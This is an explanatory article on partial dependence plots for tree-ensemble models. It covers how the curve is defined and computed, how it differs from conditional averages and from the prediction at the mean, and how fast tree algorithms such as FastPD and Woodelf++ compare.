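# Partial dependence plots for black-box ensembles, and how they can mislead

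## Tree ensembles and why their predictions are hard to read

A partial dependence plot graphs a statistical model's average prediction as one input varies. Analysts use it on models that predict well but that nobody can understand by reading them. These are usually ensembles of decision trees, which add up or average the outputs of many small models. The Stanford statistician Jerome Friedman introduced the plot in *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001), a paper on one way of building such ensembles. The plot is easy to make and looks easy to read, but it can show shapes that the data do not support, because the curve may rest on combinations of inputs that never occur, on estimation error, or on an arbitrary numbering of categories.

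The data form a table in which each row is a case (a patient, a house, a baseball player). One column is the response, the quantity to predict, and the others are features, the model's input variables. Fitting a model to the table produces a prediction function f, which takes a row's features, x = (x₁, …, xₚ), and returns a number f(x).

In a linear model the function has the form

f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

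and each coefficient β states a feature's effect outright. If β₂ is 3, then one more unit of x₂ raises the prediction by 3, for every row, from any starting value, whatever the other features are. That clarity belongs to the fitted function, though, and the world may be another matter. The statistician Leo Breiman made the point with a count: thirty features allow about 140,000 different linear regressions that use five of them. Many of these usually fit within one percent of the best, and, as Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, complained, each gives a different account of which features matter. The same caution carries over to any plot of a fitted model.

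### One regression tree, built by hand

A regression tree, which has no coefficients, sorts the rows into groups by a series of yes-or-no conditions and predicts the group's average response for every row in a group. Data on six invented baseball players is enough to build one.

| Player | Years in the major leagues | Hits last season | Salary ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 60 | 100 |
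| B | 3 | 150 | 140 |
| C | 6 | 140 | 780 |
| D | 7 | 80 | 380 |
| E | 9 | 160 | 820 |
| F | 12 | 100 | 420 |

Before any split, the best single prediction is the mean salary, 440, and the squared errors add up to 469,600. A threshold split divides the players at some value of one feature and predicts the mean salary on each side. Each of the two features has six distinct values and so five places to cut, which makes ten splits to try. Cutting years at 4.5, halfway between players B and C, gives means of 120 and 600 and reduces the total squared error to 162,400. The next-best split, hits at 155, leaves 296,320, so the split on years at 4.5 goes at the top of the tree.

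The same search then runs within each group. Among the four players with longer careers, a cut at 120 hits separates the salaries of 380 and 420 from those of 780 and 820, and the total error drops to 2,400. If the tree stops growing here, it has three end groups, or leaves, and predicts 120 for anyone with less than 4.5 years, 400 for longer-serving players with fewer than 120 hits, and 800 for the rest. The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best split available at each step without checking whether a worse split now would allow a better one later.

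The invented numbers are modelled on a real tree, which James and colleagues (2023) fitted to the logarithm of players' salaries in *Tree-Based Methods*, a chapter of the textbook *An Introduction to Statistical Learning*. The tree splits at 4.5 years and 117.5 hits, and its three leaves predict $165,174, $402,834 and $845,346. They also grew a tree with twelve leaves, but the smaller tree had lower error in cross-validation, which tests a model on rows held out of the fitting.

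As a formula, a tree with leaves R₁, …, R_J is

f(x) = c₁·1(x in R₁) + … + c_J·1(x in R_J)

where 1(·) equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise, and each c is the prediction in that leaf. Over a floor with years along one side and hits along the other, the graph of this function is a set of flat terraces with vertical drops between them. In the real baseball tree, a player with five or more years sees the predicted salary more than double between 117 and 118 hits, and then not move at all however many more hits there are. For a player in the first four years, hits make no difference. So there is no one number for the effect of an extra hit. It is zero almost everywhere and about $440,000 at a single place, for some players only.

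A single decision tree is easy to follow. Breiman once showed an assembly of Colorado judges a large tree about delays in criminal cases. One split separated out District N, which had long delays, and on the way out he overheard one judge tell another that those in District N had been dragging their feet.

A count of hits is a numeric feature. Its values are quantities, and the gap between 100 and 110 means the same as the gap between 150 and 160. An ordinal feature has values in a definite order but with no fixed spacing, such as a survey answer of "poor", "fair" or "good". A nominal feature, such as a district, has categories with no order. Another example is the type of chest pain in a heart-disease dataset that James and colleagues analyse, which can be typical angina, atypical angina, non-anginal pain or no symptoms.

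Threshold splits use only the order of a feature's values, so replacing a feature by its logarithm leaves a tree-based fit unchanged, as Friedman points out. For the same reason, the lack of defined spacing between an ordinal feature's values does not harm the fit. A nominal feature needs a different kind of split, which puts some categories on one branch and the rest on the other. For example, one split in the heart-disease tree puts atypical angina and non-anginal pain on the same side. Software that stores categories as numbers and splits them at thresholds imposes an order that the categories do not have.

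### From one tree to hundreds

A single tree makes mediocre predictions and is unstable. Breiman found that removing a random two or three percent of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error on new data. Combining many trees reduces both weaknesses.

A random forest grows many trees separately and, to predict a number, averages their predictions. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) grows each tree on its own bootstrap sample, a set of rows drawn with replacement from the training data, which leaves out about a third of the original rows. At each split the algorithm considers only a few features picked at random, and it grows the tree to full size without pruning. Choosing features at random makes the trees more varied, and averaging removes more error when the trees make different mistakes. If every split could use any feature, one strong feature would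 be the first split in nearly all the trees and make them much alike. On a standard dataset of printed letters, Breiman reported that a single tree misidentified 12.4 percent of the test letters and a forest 3.4 percent.

Boosting grows its trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier ones. For the six players, it could begin by predicting the mean salary, 440, for each. The next tree is then fitted to the residuals, meaning actual salary minus prediction. A tree with the same three leaves as before would predict residuals of −320, −40 and +360. Boosting adds only a fraction of these, say a tenth, so the predictions move to 408, 436 and 476. It then computes new residuals and fits another tree, often repeating this hundreds of times. In Friedman's simulations, shrinking each tree's contribution usually improved accuracy dramatically, for reasons that were not clear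 at the time.

Bayesian additive regression trees, or BART (Chipman, George and McCulloch, 2010), also predicts with a sum of many shallow trees. Fitting it produces many sampled prediction functions instead of one, and the differences among them reflect uncertainty about the true function.

Combining many trees makes a model hard to read. One of Friedman's boosted models estimates the titanium content of garnets from eleven other measurements, using 500 trees of six leaves each, for a total of 2,500 splits. The baseball tree has two. Any one feature may appear in hundreds of these splits, often below a split on another feature, so its influence is spread across the whole ensemble. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

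Switching to another accurate model would not obviously help. Tree ensembles have lost the clear lead they once had on tabular data, but the models that have caught up are mostly neural networks, which are no easier to read. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared boosted trees, neural networks and a pretrained "foundation model" for tables, all with default or standard settings, on a collection of 3,030 datasets and found no overall winner. *TabArena* (2025) had found that the newer methods matched or beat boosted trees on 51 small to medium-sized datasets. *Beyond IID* (2026) reports that the foundation models fall behind trees and conventional neural networks on large datasets and on data whose rows come in groups.

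### Additive effects and interactions

Sheer size is only part of what makes an ensemble hard to read. A sum of a thousand trees can be perfectly legible if each tree uses a single feature. Suppose that every tree has just one split. An analyst can then gather all the trees that split on x₁ and add them into one function g₁, do the same for x₂, and so on. With two features the result is

f(x₁, x₂) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂)

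and the effects of the features are additive. Moving x₁ from a to b changes the prediction by g₁(b) − g₁(a), whatever the value of x₂. The function g₁ need not be a straight line, but a single curve describes the feature's contribution completely.

Two features interact when no such separation is possible. The function then needs a further term that depends on both jointly:

f(x₁, x₂) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + g₁₂(x₁, x₂)

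The simplest example is the product g₁₂ = x₁x₂, where one more unit of x₁ adds x₂ to the result. The hand-built tree also has an interaction. Going from two years to six raises the predicted salary by 280 for a player with 80 hits and by 680 for a player with 150, so no single curve for years can be accurate for both players.

A tree with J leaves can combine at most J − 1 features, so larger trees allow interactions among more features. Whether this reduces prediction error much depends on the data, as Friedman's two real examples show. On the garnet data, a boosted model of two-leaf trees, which is additive by construction, had an error of 0.58, where 1 is the error of the best constant guess. Three-leaf trees reduced the error to 0.48. When the response was income, in 9,409 questionnaires from shoppers in the San Francisco Bay Area, the error was 0.60 with two-leaf trees and 0.59 with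 trees of four to twenty-one leaves.

Friedman also tried 100 artificial functions, most of them with interactions. Two-leaf trees gave the most accurate fit for eight of them, and their error was on average 23.2 percent above the lowest error for each function, compared with 2.4 percent for six-leaf trees. An analyst who chooses an additive model for its curves may therefore lose very little accuracy or quite a lot.

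### The question behind the plot

Friedman wanted to keep the larger trees and still see some of what the fitted function does. A function of one feature is easy to draw as a graph, and a function of two as a contour map or a surface, but the garnet model has eleven features, too many to draw. Holding ten of them fixed and varying the eleventh gives a graph, but when the features interact, its shape depends on the values chosen for the other ten.

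A partial dependence plot is meant to show how a model's prediction depends on one chosen feature, or a chosen pair, when the others are free to vary. Friedman proposed averaging the predictions over the values that the other features take in the data. In his account, the average is a useful summary if the shape of the graph does not depend too strongly on those values. The model only has to return predictions, so the method works for neural networks as well as for trees.

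Friedman warned that a set of partial dependence plots "can seldom provide a comprehensive depiction" of the fitted function, though it can often give "helpful clues", especially when interactions involve only a few features at a time. The plots are informative about the true relationship only to the extent that the fitted function resembles it, at least roughly. Friedman tried them on an artificial function with ten features and a known formula, and thought it unlikely that anyone could work out the formula from a series of plots. His aim was an understandable description of some important aspects of the function.

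## The partial dependence function and what it averages over

To compute Friedman's average, an analyst first sorts the features into two groups. The set S contains the feature to plot (sometimes a pair of features), and the set C contains the complement features, meaning all the others. The partial dependence function is

PD_S(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_C)] = ∫ f(x_S, x_C) · p_C(x_C) dx_C

The analyst chooses the value x_S for the plotted feature. The capital X_C is the complement features of a case picked at random from the population, and E is the average over all such picks. The integral is the same average, written as a sum of the predictions at every combination x_C, each weighted by how common that combination is, p_C(x_C). The fitted model f stays the same throughout.

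The weights p_C come from the marginal distribution of the complement features, which is their distribution in the whole population, regardless of the plotted feature's value. In a plot for age, for example, p_C keeps the association between height and weight but drops any association between age and either of them. Partial dependence therefore removes only the associations between the plotted feature and the rest. Friedman (2024), in *Function Trees*, describes this as a compromise between averaging over the data as they stand, which would keep every association among the features, and treating all the features as independent, which would keep none.

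The formula does not include the response variable. Scrambling the response column after the model is fitted would not change the curve, because the curve describes only the model's predictions.

In practice nobody knows the population distribution, so the n rows of the data stand in for it:

PD_S(x_S) ≈ (1/n) · [f(x_S, x_1C) + f(x_S, x_2C) + … + f(x_S, x_nC)]

Here x_iC means the complement values in row i. *pdp* (Greenwell, 2017), a paper on a software package for these plots, describes computing one point of the curve by copying the training data, replacing every value in the plotted column with the same constant, and averaging the model's predictions for the altered rows. Repeating this with other constants gives the rest of the curve. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses patients as an example, setting everyone's age to 20, leaving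 the rest of each record alone, and averaging the predictions. It then does the same for 30, and so on up to 80.

Categorical features work the same way. The textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* uses a model of daily bicycle rentals with season as one feature. The model's partial dependence on season is four numbers, one per season. To compute the number for summer, the analyst relabels every day in the data as a summer day, including those in January, and averages the predicted rentals.

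### Four rows, worked in full

Take a dataset with two features and four rows, (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 2), and suppose the fitted model is

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2x₂

For the partial dependence on x₁, each row keeps its own x₂ while x₁ takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn. That makes sixteen predictions:

| Row (x₁, x₂) | x₁ set to 0 | x₁ set to 1 | x₁ set to 2 | x₁ set to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
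| (0, 0) | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | **3** | 4 | 5 |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 3 | **4** | 5 |
| (3, 2) | 4 | 5 | 6 | **7** |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The bottom row is the partial dependence function, with values 2, 3, 4 and 5. Its slope is 1, which is the coefficient of x₁ in the formula. Its height comes from x₂, which averages 1 over the four rows and so contributes 2 at every point.

The bold numbers on the diagonal are the predictions for the actual rows. Most of the other cells are for combinations that do not appear in the data, such as (3, 0). This is harmless here because the formula is known and holds everywhere, but it can do a lot of harm with a fitted ensemble.

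### Why not average only the rows that have the value?

There is an obvious alternative. For each value of x₁, average the predictions over only those rows that actually have it. In the example every value belongs to a single row, so the result is the diagonal of the table: 0, 3, 4, 7. This is the conditional average,

E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

where the vertical bar means "among cases with". It needs no invented rows, which is a real attraction.

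The best straight line through 0, 3, 4, 7 has a slope of 2.2, even though raising x₁ by one adds only 1 to the prediction for every row. The extra 1.2 comes entirely from x₂, which tends to be 0.6 higher for each unit of x₁ and adds 2 to the prediction for each unit of x₂. Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, recognise this as omitted variable bias, the error a regression makes when it leaves out a relevant feature and attributes that feature's effect to a correlated one.

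Friedman rejected the conditional average for this reason. It reflects both the model's use of the plotted feature and, in his words, "apparent dependencies induced solely by the associations" between that feature and the others. The extreme case is a feature that the model ignores. If the model were f = 2x₂, the conditional average would still rise from 0 to 4 as x₁ went from 0 to 3, while the partial dependence on x₁ would be 2 everywhere.

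Analysts sometimes want that flat line. *Flexibly Estimating and Interpreting Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Laparoscopic Surgery* (2023) applies partial dependence to a function that estimates the effect of keyhole surgery from patients' characteristics. If the effect varies only because of characteristics other than age, for example, the curve for age is flat, which the paper describes as an advantage of the method. The paper also estimates conditional averages and describes the two approaches as complementary.

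*Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) departs from Friedman's preference, treating the broken link between the plotted feature and the rest as a deficiency and correcting it by plotting conditional averages. The corrected curve follows the observed average responses closely. But a conditional average will do that whenever the model fits well, so the agreement is weak evidence about which curve better describes how the model uses the feature. A partial dependence curve can miss the data without being wrong. If the four-row model fitted perfectly, the observed responses would be 0, 3, 4 and 7, and the partial dependence curve would miss the first and the last by 2 while having exactly the right slope.

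The conditional average is the right one for finding what the model predicts, on average, for cases that have a given value of the feature. As *Model Interpretation* (2018) points out, though, it can amount to modelling the response on that one feature alone. When the ensemble is accurate, a smooth line through a scatterplot of the response against the feature gives nearly the same curve. Friedman's average is better for seeing how the model itself uses the feature, though it averages over invented rows.

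Partial dependence plots are easy to confuse with plots of the conditional average because both are called "marginal plots". Apley and Zhu follow a common usage in applying the term to plots of the conditional average. They note that the boosting package gbm uses it for partial dependence plots, presumably because those average over a marginal distribution.

### What the curve recovers exactly

Suppose the model is additive in the two groups of features:

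f(x) = g(x_S) + h(x_C)

Averaging over X_C leaves g(x_S) alone, since x_S is the same in every term, and so

PD_S(x_S) = g(x_S) + E[h(X_C)]

The last term is a constant, so the curve has exactly the shape of g, however complicated g is and however strongly the features are correlated. The conditional average replaces this constant with E[h(X_C) | X_S = x_S], which generally varies with x_S unless the two groups of features are independent.

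The constant carries no information about g, because adding 5 to g and subtracting 5 from h leaves every prediction unchanged. Friedman therefore shifts each curve to average zero over the data, which turns 2, 3, 4, 5 into −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5. His two-leaf-tree model of shoppers' incomes is additive, so the plots completely describe each feature's contribution. The curve for age peaks in the 45 to 54 age group.

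Additive recovery can be used to train a model as well as to interpret it. *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence* (2026) proposes using partial dependence to constrain neural networks during training. It starts with the case where the modeller already knows the formula for one feature's additive effect, which gives a known curve for the network's partial dependence to match.

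Products work almost as well. If

f(x) = g(x_S) · h(x_C)

then g(x_S) is a common factor of every term in the average, and

PD_S(x_S) = g(x_S) · E[h(X_C)]

With f = x₁x₂ on the four rows, x₂ averages 1, so the partial dependence on x₁ is the straight line 0, 1, 2, 3, the same as x₁. The conditional average is 0, 1, 2, 6. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) proves the product result for a model built in stages, where each stage is a product of one function per feature. The one-feature curves then determine each stage up to a single constant.

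The factor in "up to a factor" may be negative, which turns the curve upside down, or zero, which makes it flat. Apley and Zhu consider f = x₁x₂, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0. The average of x₂ is zero, so the partial dependence on x₁ is zero everywhere, and by symmetry so is the partial dependence on x₂. Both curves are flat even though the model's predictions depend entirely on these two features. Apley and Zhu doubt that recovering a product in this way is desirable when the features are correlated, but they call the debate "largely academic" because, with an interaction this strong, neither curve should be read without the joint effect.

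### When the model is neither a sum nor a product

Most fitted ensembles are neither. In the hand-built baseball tree, the prediction after 4.5 years is 400 or 800, depending on hits, and three of the six players fall on each side of the hits split. The partial dependence on years is 120 up to the threshold and (400 + 800)/2 = 600 beyond it, a jump of 480. But the jump is 280 for half the players and 680 for the other half, so no player's prediction changes by 480.

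A formula in Friedman's 2024 paper gives the general rule. Write the model as a part that does not involve the plotted feature, plus a sum of products:

f(x) = a(x_C) + u₁(x_S)·v₁(x_C) + … + u_K(x_S)·v_K(x_C)

Any sum of trees has this form, since the conditions that lead to a leaf divide into those on the plotted feature and those on the others. Averaging replaces each v by its mean, and up to a constant the partial dependence is

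E[v₁(X_C)]·u₁(x_S) + … + E[v_K(X_C)]·u_K(x_S)

The curve is a weighted average of the shapes u₁ to u_K, and the data determine the weights. If five players in six had fewer than 120 hits, the same tree would show a jump of about 347 instead of 480. Friedman notes that when features interact, their effect has no single well-defined form, and that any average "confounds" the properties of the function with those of the data. Two analysts who apply the same model to different populations can therefore draw different curves that are both correct.

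Friedman's 2024 paper also gives a way to check how much breaking the link between features matters. His "partial association" function drops the part a(x_C) and then weights each u by the average of v among cases with similar values of u, so the weight varies along the curve. Dropping a(x_C) first avoids the fault of the ordinary conditional average, so for x₁ + 2x₂ the partial association and the partial dependence have the same shape. For x₁x₂ on the four rows, the partial association is 0, 1, 2, 6 and the partial dependence is 0, 1, 2, 3. The two can differ only when the plotted feature both interacts with another feature and is associated with it. If they look alike for a fitted model, the associations have little influence on the curve.

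Under the strong condition that all the features are independent of one another, the partial dependence curves together approximate the model as well as any set of one-feature curves can. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) prove this in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They add the centred partial dependence curves of all the features to the mean prediction, and show that no other additive function approximates the model with a smaller mean squared error. With independent features, the marginal and conditional averages coincide, and what remains after subtracting the curves averages zero at every value of every single feature. The remainder is therefore pure interaction, and no further one-feature curve could capture any of it.

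With correlated features the guarantee fails, and it can fail badly. Go back to f = x₁x₂ with two normal features of mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.9. Both partial dependence curves are flat, so their sum explains none of the variation in the predictions. But

x₁x₂ = ½x₁² + ½x₂² − ½(x₁ − x₂)²

and when x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal the last term is small. The additive function ½x₁² + ½x₂², shifted by a constant, accounts for about 99 percent of the variance. Two U-shaped curves would have summarised this model's predictions almost perfectly. They would also have been misleading about what happens when x₁ changes and x₂ stays put, which is a straight line whose slope is x₂.

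Real data often violate the condition too. Selbæk and Hammer compared explanation methods on 13 real datasets and four kinds of model, including random forests and boosted trees, by how well each method's curves reproduced the model's predictions on unseen rows. In 48 percent of the cases that used another method, that method did better than the sum of the partial dependence curves. This shows that partial dependence is the best additive summary only when the features are close to independent. It does not show that the partial dependence curves were wrong about the models, because a curve scores better on this test if it picks up the effects of correlated features, as the conditional average does.

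### The average prediction and the prediction at the average

People often use the term "partial dependence plot" for a different curve as well. To draw it, the analyst invents one typical case, with every complement feature at its mean, and plots the model's prediction for that case as the chosen feature varies. This takes one prediction per point instead of n, because it doesn't average predictions over the rows.

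In a linear model, fixing the other features at their means gives the same result as averaging the predictions over them. In the four-row example, fixing x₂ at its mean of 1 gives x₁ + 2, which is again 2, 3, 4, 5. People may still confuse the two methods partly because the first example most of them try is linear.

Now let f = x₁·x₂², with x₂ equal to 0 in half the rows and 2 in the other half. The mean of x₂² is (0 + 4)/2 = 2, so the partial dependence on x₁ is 2x₁. Its slope of 2 is the average effect of adding one unit to x₁, which changes the prediction by 0 in half the rows and by 4 in the rest. Fixing x₂ at its mean of 1 instead gives a prediction of x₁, with a slope of 1, but no row has x₂ = 1.

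The problem is worse with trees because their predictions jump at thresholds. The six baseball players average 115 hits, which is below the tree's threshold of 120, so with hits held at the mean, the curve for years jumps by 280. The median is exactly 120, which falls in the other leaf, so with hits held at the median, the curve jumps by 680. Using the median instead of the mean ought to be a minor choice, but here it more than doubles the apparent effect of experience. Partial dependence gives a jump of 480.

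Greenwell describes an R package, plotmo, that by default holds the other numeric features at their medians and the other categorical features at their first level instead of averaging over them. Its author calls the result "a poor man's partial dependence plot". Greenwell notes that this method is faster and less accurate than partial dependence, and that it gives a curve of the same shape when the model has no interactions.

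Some software uses the term "partial dependence" for a different calculation. *Zero-Inflated Model Lab* (Rodriguez de Rivera Ortega, 2026) presents a web application for ecologists who analyse counts with many zeros. Its "partial dependence" tab fixes the other numeric features at their means and the categorical ones at a reference level, instead of averaging over their observed values. For some of its models the mislabelling is fairly harmless. In the Poisson and negative binomial models, the expected count is the exponential of a linear formula, which is a product of one factor per feature, so the curve has the right shape but the wrong height. The models that treat zeros separately also estimate the probability of a zero, which follows an S-shaped curve. Averaging many S-curves with different midpoints gives a gentler slope than the single curve at the means, so the tab also gets the shape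 wrong for these models and makes the feature look more decisive than it is on average.

The opposite mistake is to compute partial dependence correctly but describe it incorrectly. Zhu and Rastelli (2026), in *Green Finance and Carbon Emissions*, fitted BART to data on 30 Chinese provinces and plotted the partial dependence of carbon emissions per unit of GDP on an index of green finance. Their formula correctly averages over the training rows, but they describe the other variables as "held at their average levels". The curve, which rises until the index reaches about 0.3 and then falls, is an average over all the provinces and years in the training data. A reader who takes the description literally will think it shows a province that is average in every other respect. The distinction matters for this model because the green finance index often appears in the same branches as energy consumption,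 a sign that the two may interact. Another feature, region, is eastern, central or western, so it has no average level.

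## Computing the curve for trees

The direct way to compute the curve is to overwrite the plotted column with one value after another and average the predictions each time. The amount of computation depends partly on the grid, the set of values at which the analyst computes the curve.

Computing a curve with k grid points from n rows and T trees takes k × n × T tree traversals, each sending one row down one tree. With 100 grid points, 10,000 rows and 500 trees, that is 500 million traversals. Plotting every feature multiplies the count by the number of features, and plotting a pair of features takes k² grid points instead of k. BART requires a separate curve for each of its sampled prediction functions. For large datasets, Friedman suggested averaging over a random subset of the rows.

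### Where to put the grid points

The grid points can be evenly spaced or placed at quantiles of the feature, with the same number of rows between neighboring points. Suppose 90 percent of the households in a dataset earn up to $100,000 and the rest earn up to $1 million. Ten evenly spaced points, at $100,000, $200,000 and so on, leave a single point for 90 percent of the households. With ten quantile points, nine are at or below $100,000 and the last is at $1 million, joined to the ninth by a long straight line. The quantile grid therefore gives more detail where the model had plenty of data to learn from, while the even grid gives more at high incomes, where the curve is based on few households.

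By default, the *partial_dependence* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, computes the curve at 100 equally spaced points between the feature's 5th and 95th percentiles. About a tenth of the rows therefore lie beyond the ends of the curve. If the feature has fewer than 100 distinct values, the function uses those values instead. Analysts can also supply their own grid.

The line looks the same whether the data are dense or sparse, so many plots have small marks along the horizontal axis to show where the data lie. scikit-learn places them at the deciles, with a tenth of the rows between each mark and the next. In the household example, all nine marks would be at or below $100,000, and readers would have reason to be cautious about the curve in the long unmarked stretch to the right.

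Tree ensembles allow a third kind of grid, made up of the thresholds where the trees split on the plotted feature. The curve is a step function that can change only at those thresholds, so computing it there gives the whole curve. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF++*, call this a "full" partial dependence plot. In their fraud-detection model, the transaction amount had 66 thresholds. Those 66 points reproduced the curve exactly, while 100 evenly spaced points did not locate every jump.

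A grid most easily misses narrow spikes in the curve. Wettenstein and colleagues imagine a fraud model that has learned to assign a higher fraud risk to people who leave their annual salary at a form's default value of 60,000. A grid of 1,000 points could skip that value. Joining the points with straight lines also turns jumps into slopes, which look like gradual effects that the model does not have.

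### Friedman's shortcut

For trees, Friedman also proposed a much faster calculation that does not go back to the data. It needs only the tree and the share of training rows that went each way at every split. For each grid value, it starts at the top of the tree with a weight of 1 and works down:

- At a split on the plotted feature, it follows the branch that the grid value belongs to and keeps the weight unchanged.
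- At a split on any other feature, it takes both branches and multiplies the weight in each by the share of training rows that went that way.

A point on a tree's curve is the sum of the leaf predictions, each multiplied by the weight that reaches that leaf. For an ensemble, the trees' curves are added or averaged in the same way as their predictions.

Take the hand-built baseball tree, with hits as the plotted feature and a grid value of 100. The top split is on years, so the calculation takes both branches. Two of the six players went left, which sends a weight of 1/3 to the leaf that predicts 120. The other 2/3 goes right and meets the split on hits. Since 100 is below the threshold of 120, all of it continues to the leaf that predicts 400. The result is

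(1/3)·120 + (2/3)·400 ≈ 307

At 150 hits, the last leaf is the one that predicts 800, and the result is about 573. The direct method gives the same two numbers, using six predictions for each. With six million players, the direct method would need six million predictions for each point, while the weighted traversal would take no longer than before.

### When the two methods disagree

The two methods can also give very different curves. Take 100 rows with two yes-or-no features, coded 0 and 1, that agree in 90 of the rows:

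| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 45 rows | 5 rows |
| x₁ = 1 | 5 rows | 45 rows |

Suppose a tree splits first on x₁ and then on x₂ in both branches, and predicts 0 wherever x₂ is 0 and 10 wherever x₂ is 1. It always predicts 10·x₂, so x₁ has no effect on the prediction.

The direct method correctly gives a flat curve for x₁. Overwriting x₁ changes no prediction, and half the rows have x₂ = 1, so the average is 5 at both values of x₁.

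The traversal begins at the split on x₁. For x₁ = 0, it goes left with its full weight of 1. Of the 50 training rows in that branch, 45 have x₂ = 0 and 5 have x₂ = 1, so the result is 0.9·0 + 0.1·10 = 1. For x₁ = 1, the shares are reversed and the result is 9, so the plot rises steeply even though x₁ doesn't affect the model's predictions.

The error comes from the shares at the lower splits. Setting x₁ to 0 in every row would send all 100 rows into the left branch, and half of them have x₂ = 1. But the traversal uses the shares among only the 50 rows that actually went there. In this tree, it therefore computes the conditional average, which Friedman rejected because it mixes in the effects of associated features.

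The result changes if the tree splits on x₂ first. The traversal then uses the shares at the top of the tree, half and half, and gets the correct value of 5, even though the tree's predictions are the same. So the curve depends on the order of the splits, which can differ between trees that compute the same function.

A greedy search on these data would choose x₂ for the first split. But a random forest considers only a few features at each split, so x₁ would often come first as a stand-in for x₂. If half the trees split first on x₁ and half on x₂, the traversal would give about 3 and 7.

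The traversal goes wrong in this way only if a split on the plotted feature is above a split on another feature and the two features are associated. It is exact for an ensemble of two-leaf trees because each tree has only one split. It gave the correct curve for hits in the baseball tree because the split on hits is at the bottom.

More data does not fix the problem. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* with two trees that have the same four leaves and the same predictions but split on their two features in opposite orders. At the value of x₁ that they examine, the partial dependence is −0.5. The traversal gives −0.5 for one tree and 5 for the other, and the second estimate stays near 5 however many rows there are. Their formal result concerns SHAP values, which divide a single prediction among the features. A popular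 fast algorithm for computing these values uses the same weights as Friedman's traversal. It assigns x₁ a value of 4.25 in one tree and −1.25 in the other, but the correct value for both is 1.5.

Liu and colleagues also tested how much this matters on 96 benchmark datasets. They fitted boosted trees to each one, separated the predictions into one-feature effects and interactions, and measured the average size of the largest of these components. The traversal's figures were off by more than 30 percent in 33 datasets. An exact calculation on a sample of only 100 rows was off by that much in 9, and on 50 rows in 18. The test measured the size of the effects, not the shape of the curves, but it suggests that averaging over a sample of rows is safer than the traversal when the data are too large for the direct method.

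### Exact curves without the wait

Liu and colleagues offer an algorithm, FastPD, that computes the same average as the direct method in much less time. It relies on the fact that a single tree's partial dependence is a sum over its leaves, in which each leaf contributes the product of three factors:

- the leaf's prediction
- 1 if the grid value meets the leaf's conditions on the plotted feature, and 0 otherwise
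- the share of all rows that meet the leaf's conditions on the other features

FastPD counts rows to compute the third factor, which the traversal approximates by multiplying shares on the way down. It passes the data down each tree once and records, for every leaf, which rows would reach it if the splits on a given set of features did not exist. In the 100-row example, 5 rows reach the leaf for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, but 50 would reach it without the split on x₁. For the curve on x₁, FastPD therefore gives this leaf a weight of 50/100, while the traversal gives it 5/50.

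After that single pass, FastPD can compute any grid point from the stored counts. The work grows with the number of rows plus the number of points, not their product. In one test with 20 trees and seven features, Liu and colleagues computed the partial dependence for every possible set of features, using the same 8,000 rows as both data and evaluation points. The direct method took almost four hours, and FastPD took 1.26 seconds.

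FastPD is also consistent, meaning that its estimate converges to the population value as the number of rows grows. This follows from the law of large numbers, because FastPD's result is an ordinary average over rows, and it holds even when the features are correlated. The guarantee applies to the fitted model. Liu and colleagues also prove a result about the true function behind the data, but it requires the model to become accurate at every combination of feature values. This is hard to achieve when features are strongly correlated, because some combinations hardly ever occur.

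Woodelf++, the algorithm of Wettenstein and colleagues, is faster still. It breaks each tree into its separate paths from top to leaf, and it computes the curves for all features in one run. They compared it with the alternatives on 100 boosted trees, each at most six levels deep, for two large datasets. The fraud data have 472,432 rows and 397 features, and a dataset of network intrusions has 4,898,431 rows and 127 features. These are the times for plotting every feature without a graphics processor:

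| Method | Grid points per feature | Fraud data | Intrusion data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (scikit-learn) | 5 | 58.5 minutes | 72.1 minutes |
| Direct (scikit-learn) | 100 | 19 hours (estimate) | 17 hours (estimate) |
| Traversal (scikit-learn) | 5 | 3.3 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| FastPD | 100 | 99 seconds | 519 seconds |
| Woodelf++ | 100 | 14.8 seconds | 96.2 seconds |
| Woodelf++ | every threshold | 11.8 seconds | 90.3 seconds |

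The 17-hour estimate is probably too high. Wettenstein and colleagues multiplied the time for ten points by ten, but on the intrusion data, going from five points to ten increased the running time by only 39 percent. Extrapolating linearly from the two measured times gives about ten hours, which is still several hundred times as long as Woodelf++ took. To check accuracy, the researchers compared Woodelf++'s five-point curves with scikit-learn's on 1,000 rows of the fraud data, and no value differed by more than 0.00001.

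Woodelf++ helps little on small datasets. On 353 rows of diabetes data, it took 0.39 seconds to draw five-point curves, while the direct method took 0.25. Deep trees are a bigger problem, because Woodelf++'s running time roughly doubles with each extra level. On the fraud data, it rose from 11 seconds at a depth of six to 142 seconds at a depth of ten. FastPD has a similar problem with memory. Boosted trees are usually shallow enough for both algorithms, but the full-size trees of a random forest may be far too deep. For those, running the direct method on a sample of rows may remain the practical choice.

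### Which method the software uses

scikit-learn offers both older methods, calling the direct one "brute" and the traversal "recursion". The traversal is the default for boosted trees, whether they predict numbers or classes, and for single trees and random forests that predict numbers. Everything else gets the direct method, including random forests that predict classes. The user guide, scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, warns that the two methods "will likely disagree" when features are correlated.

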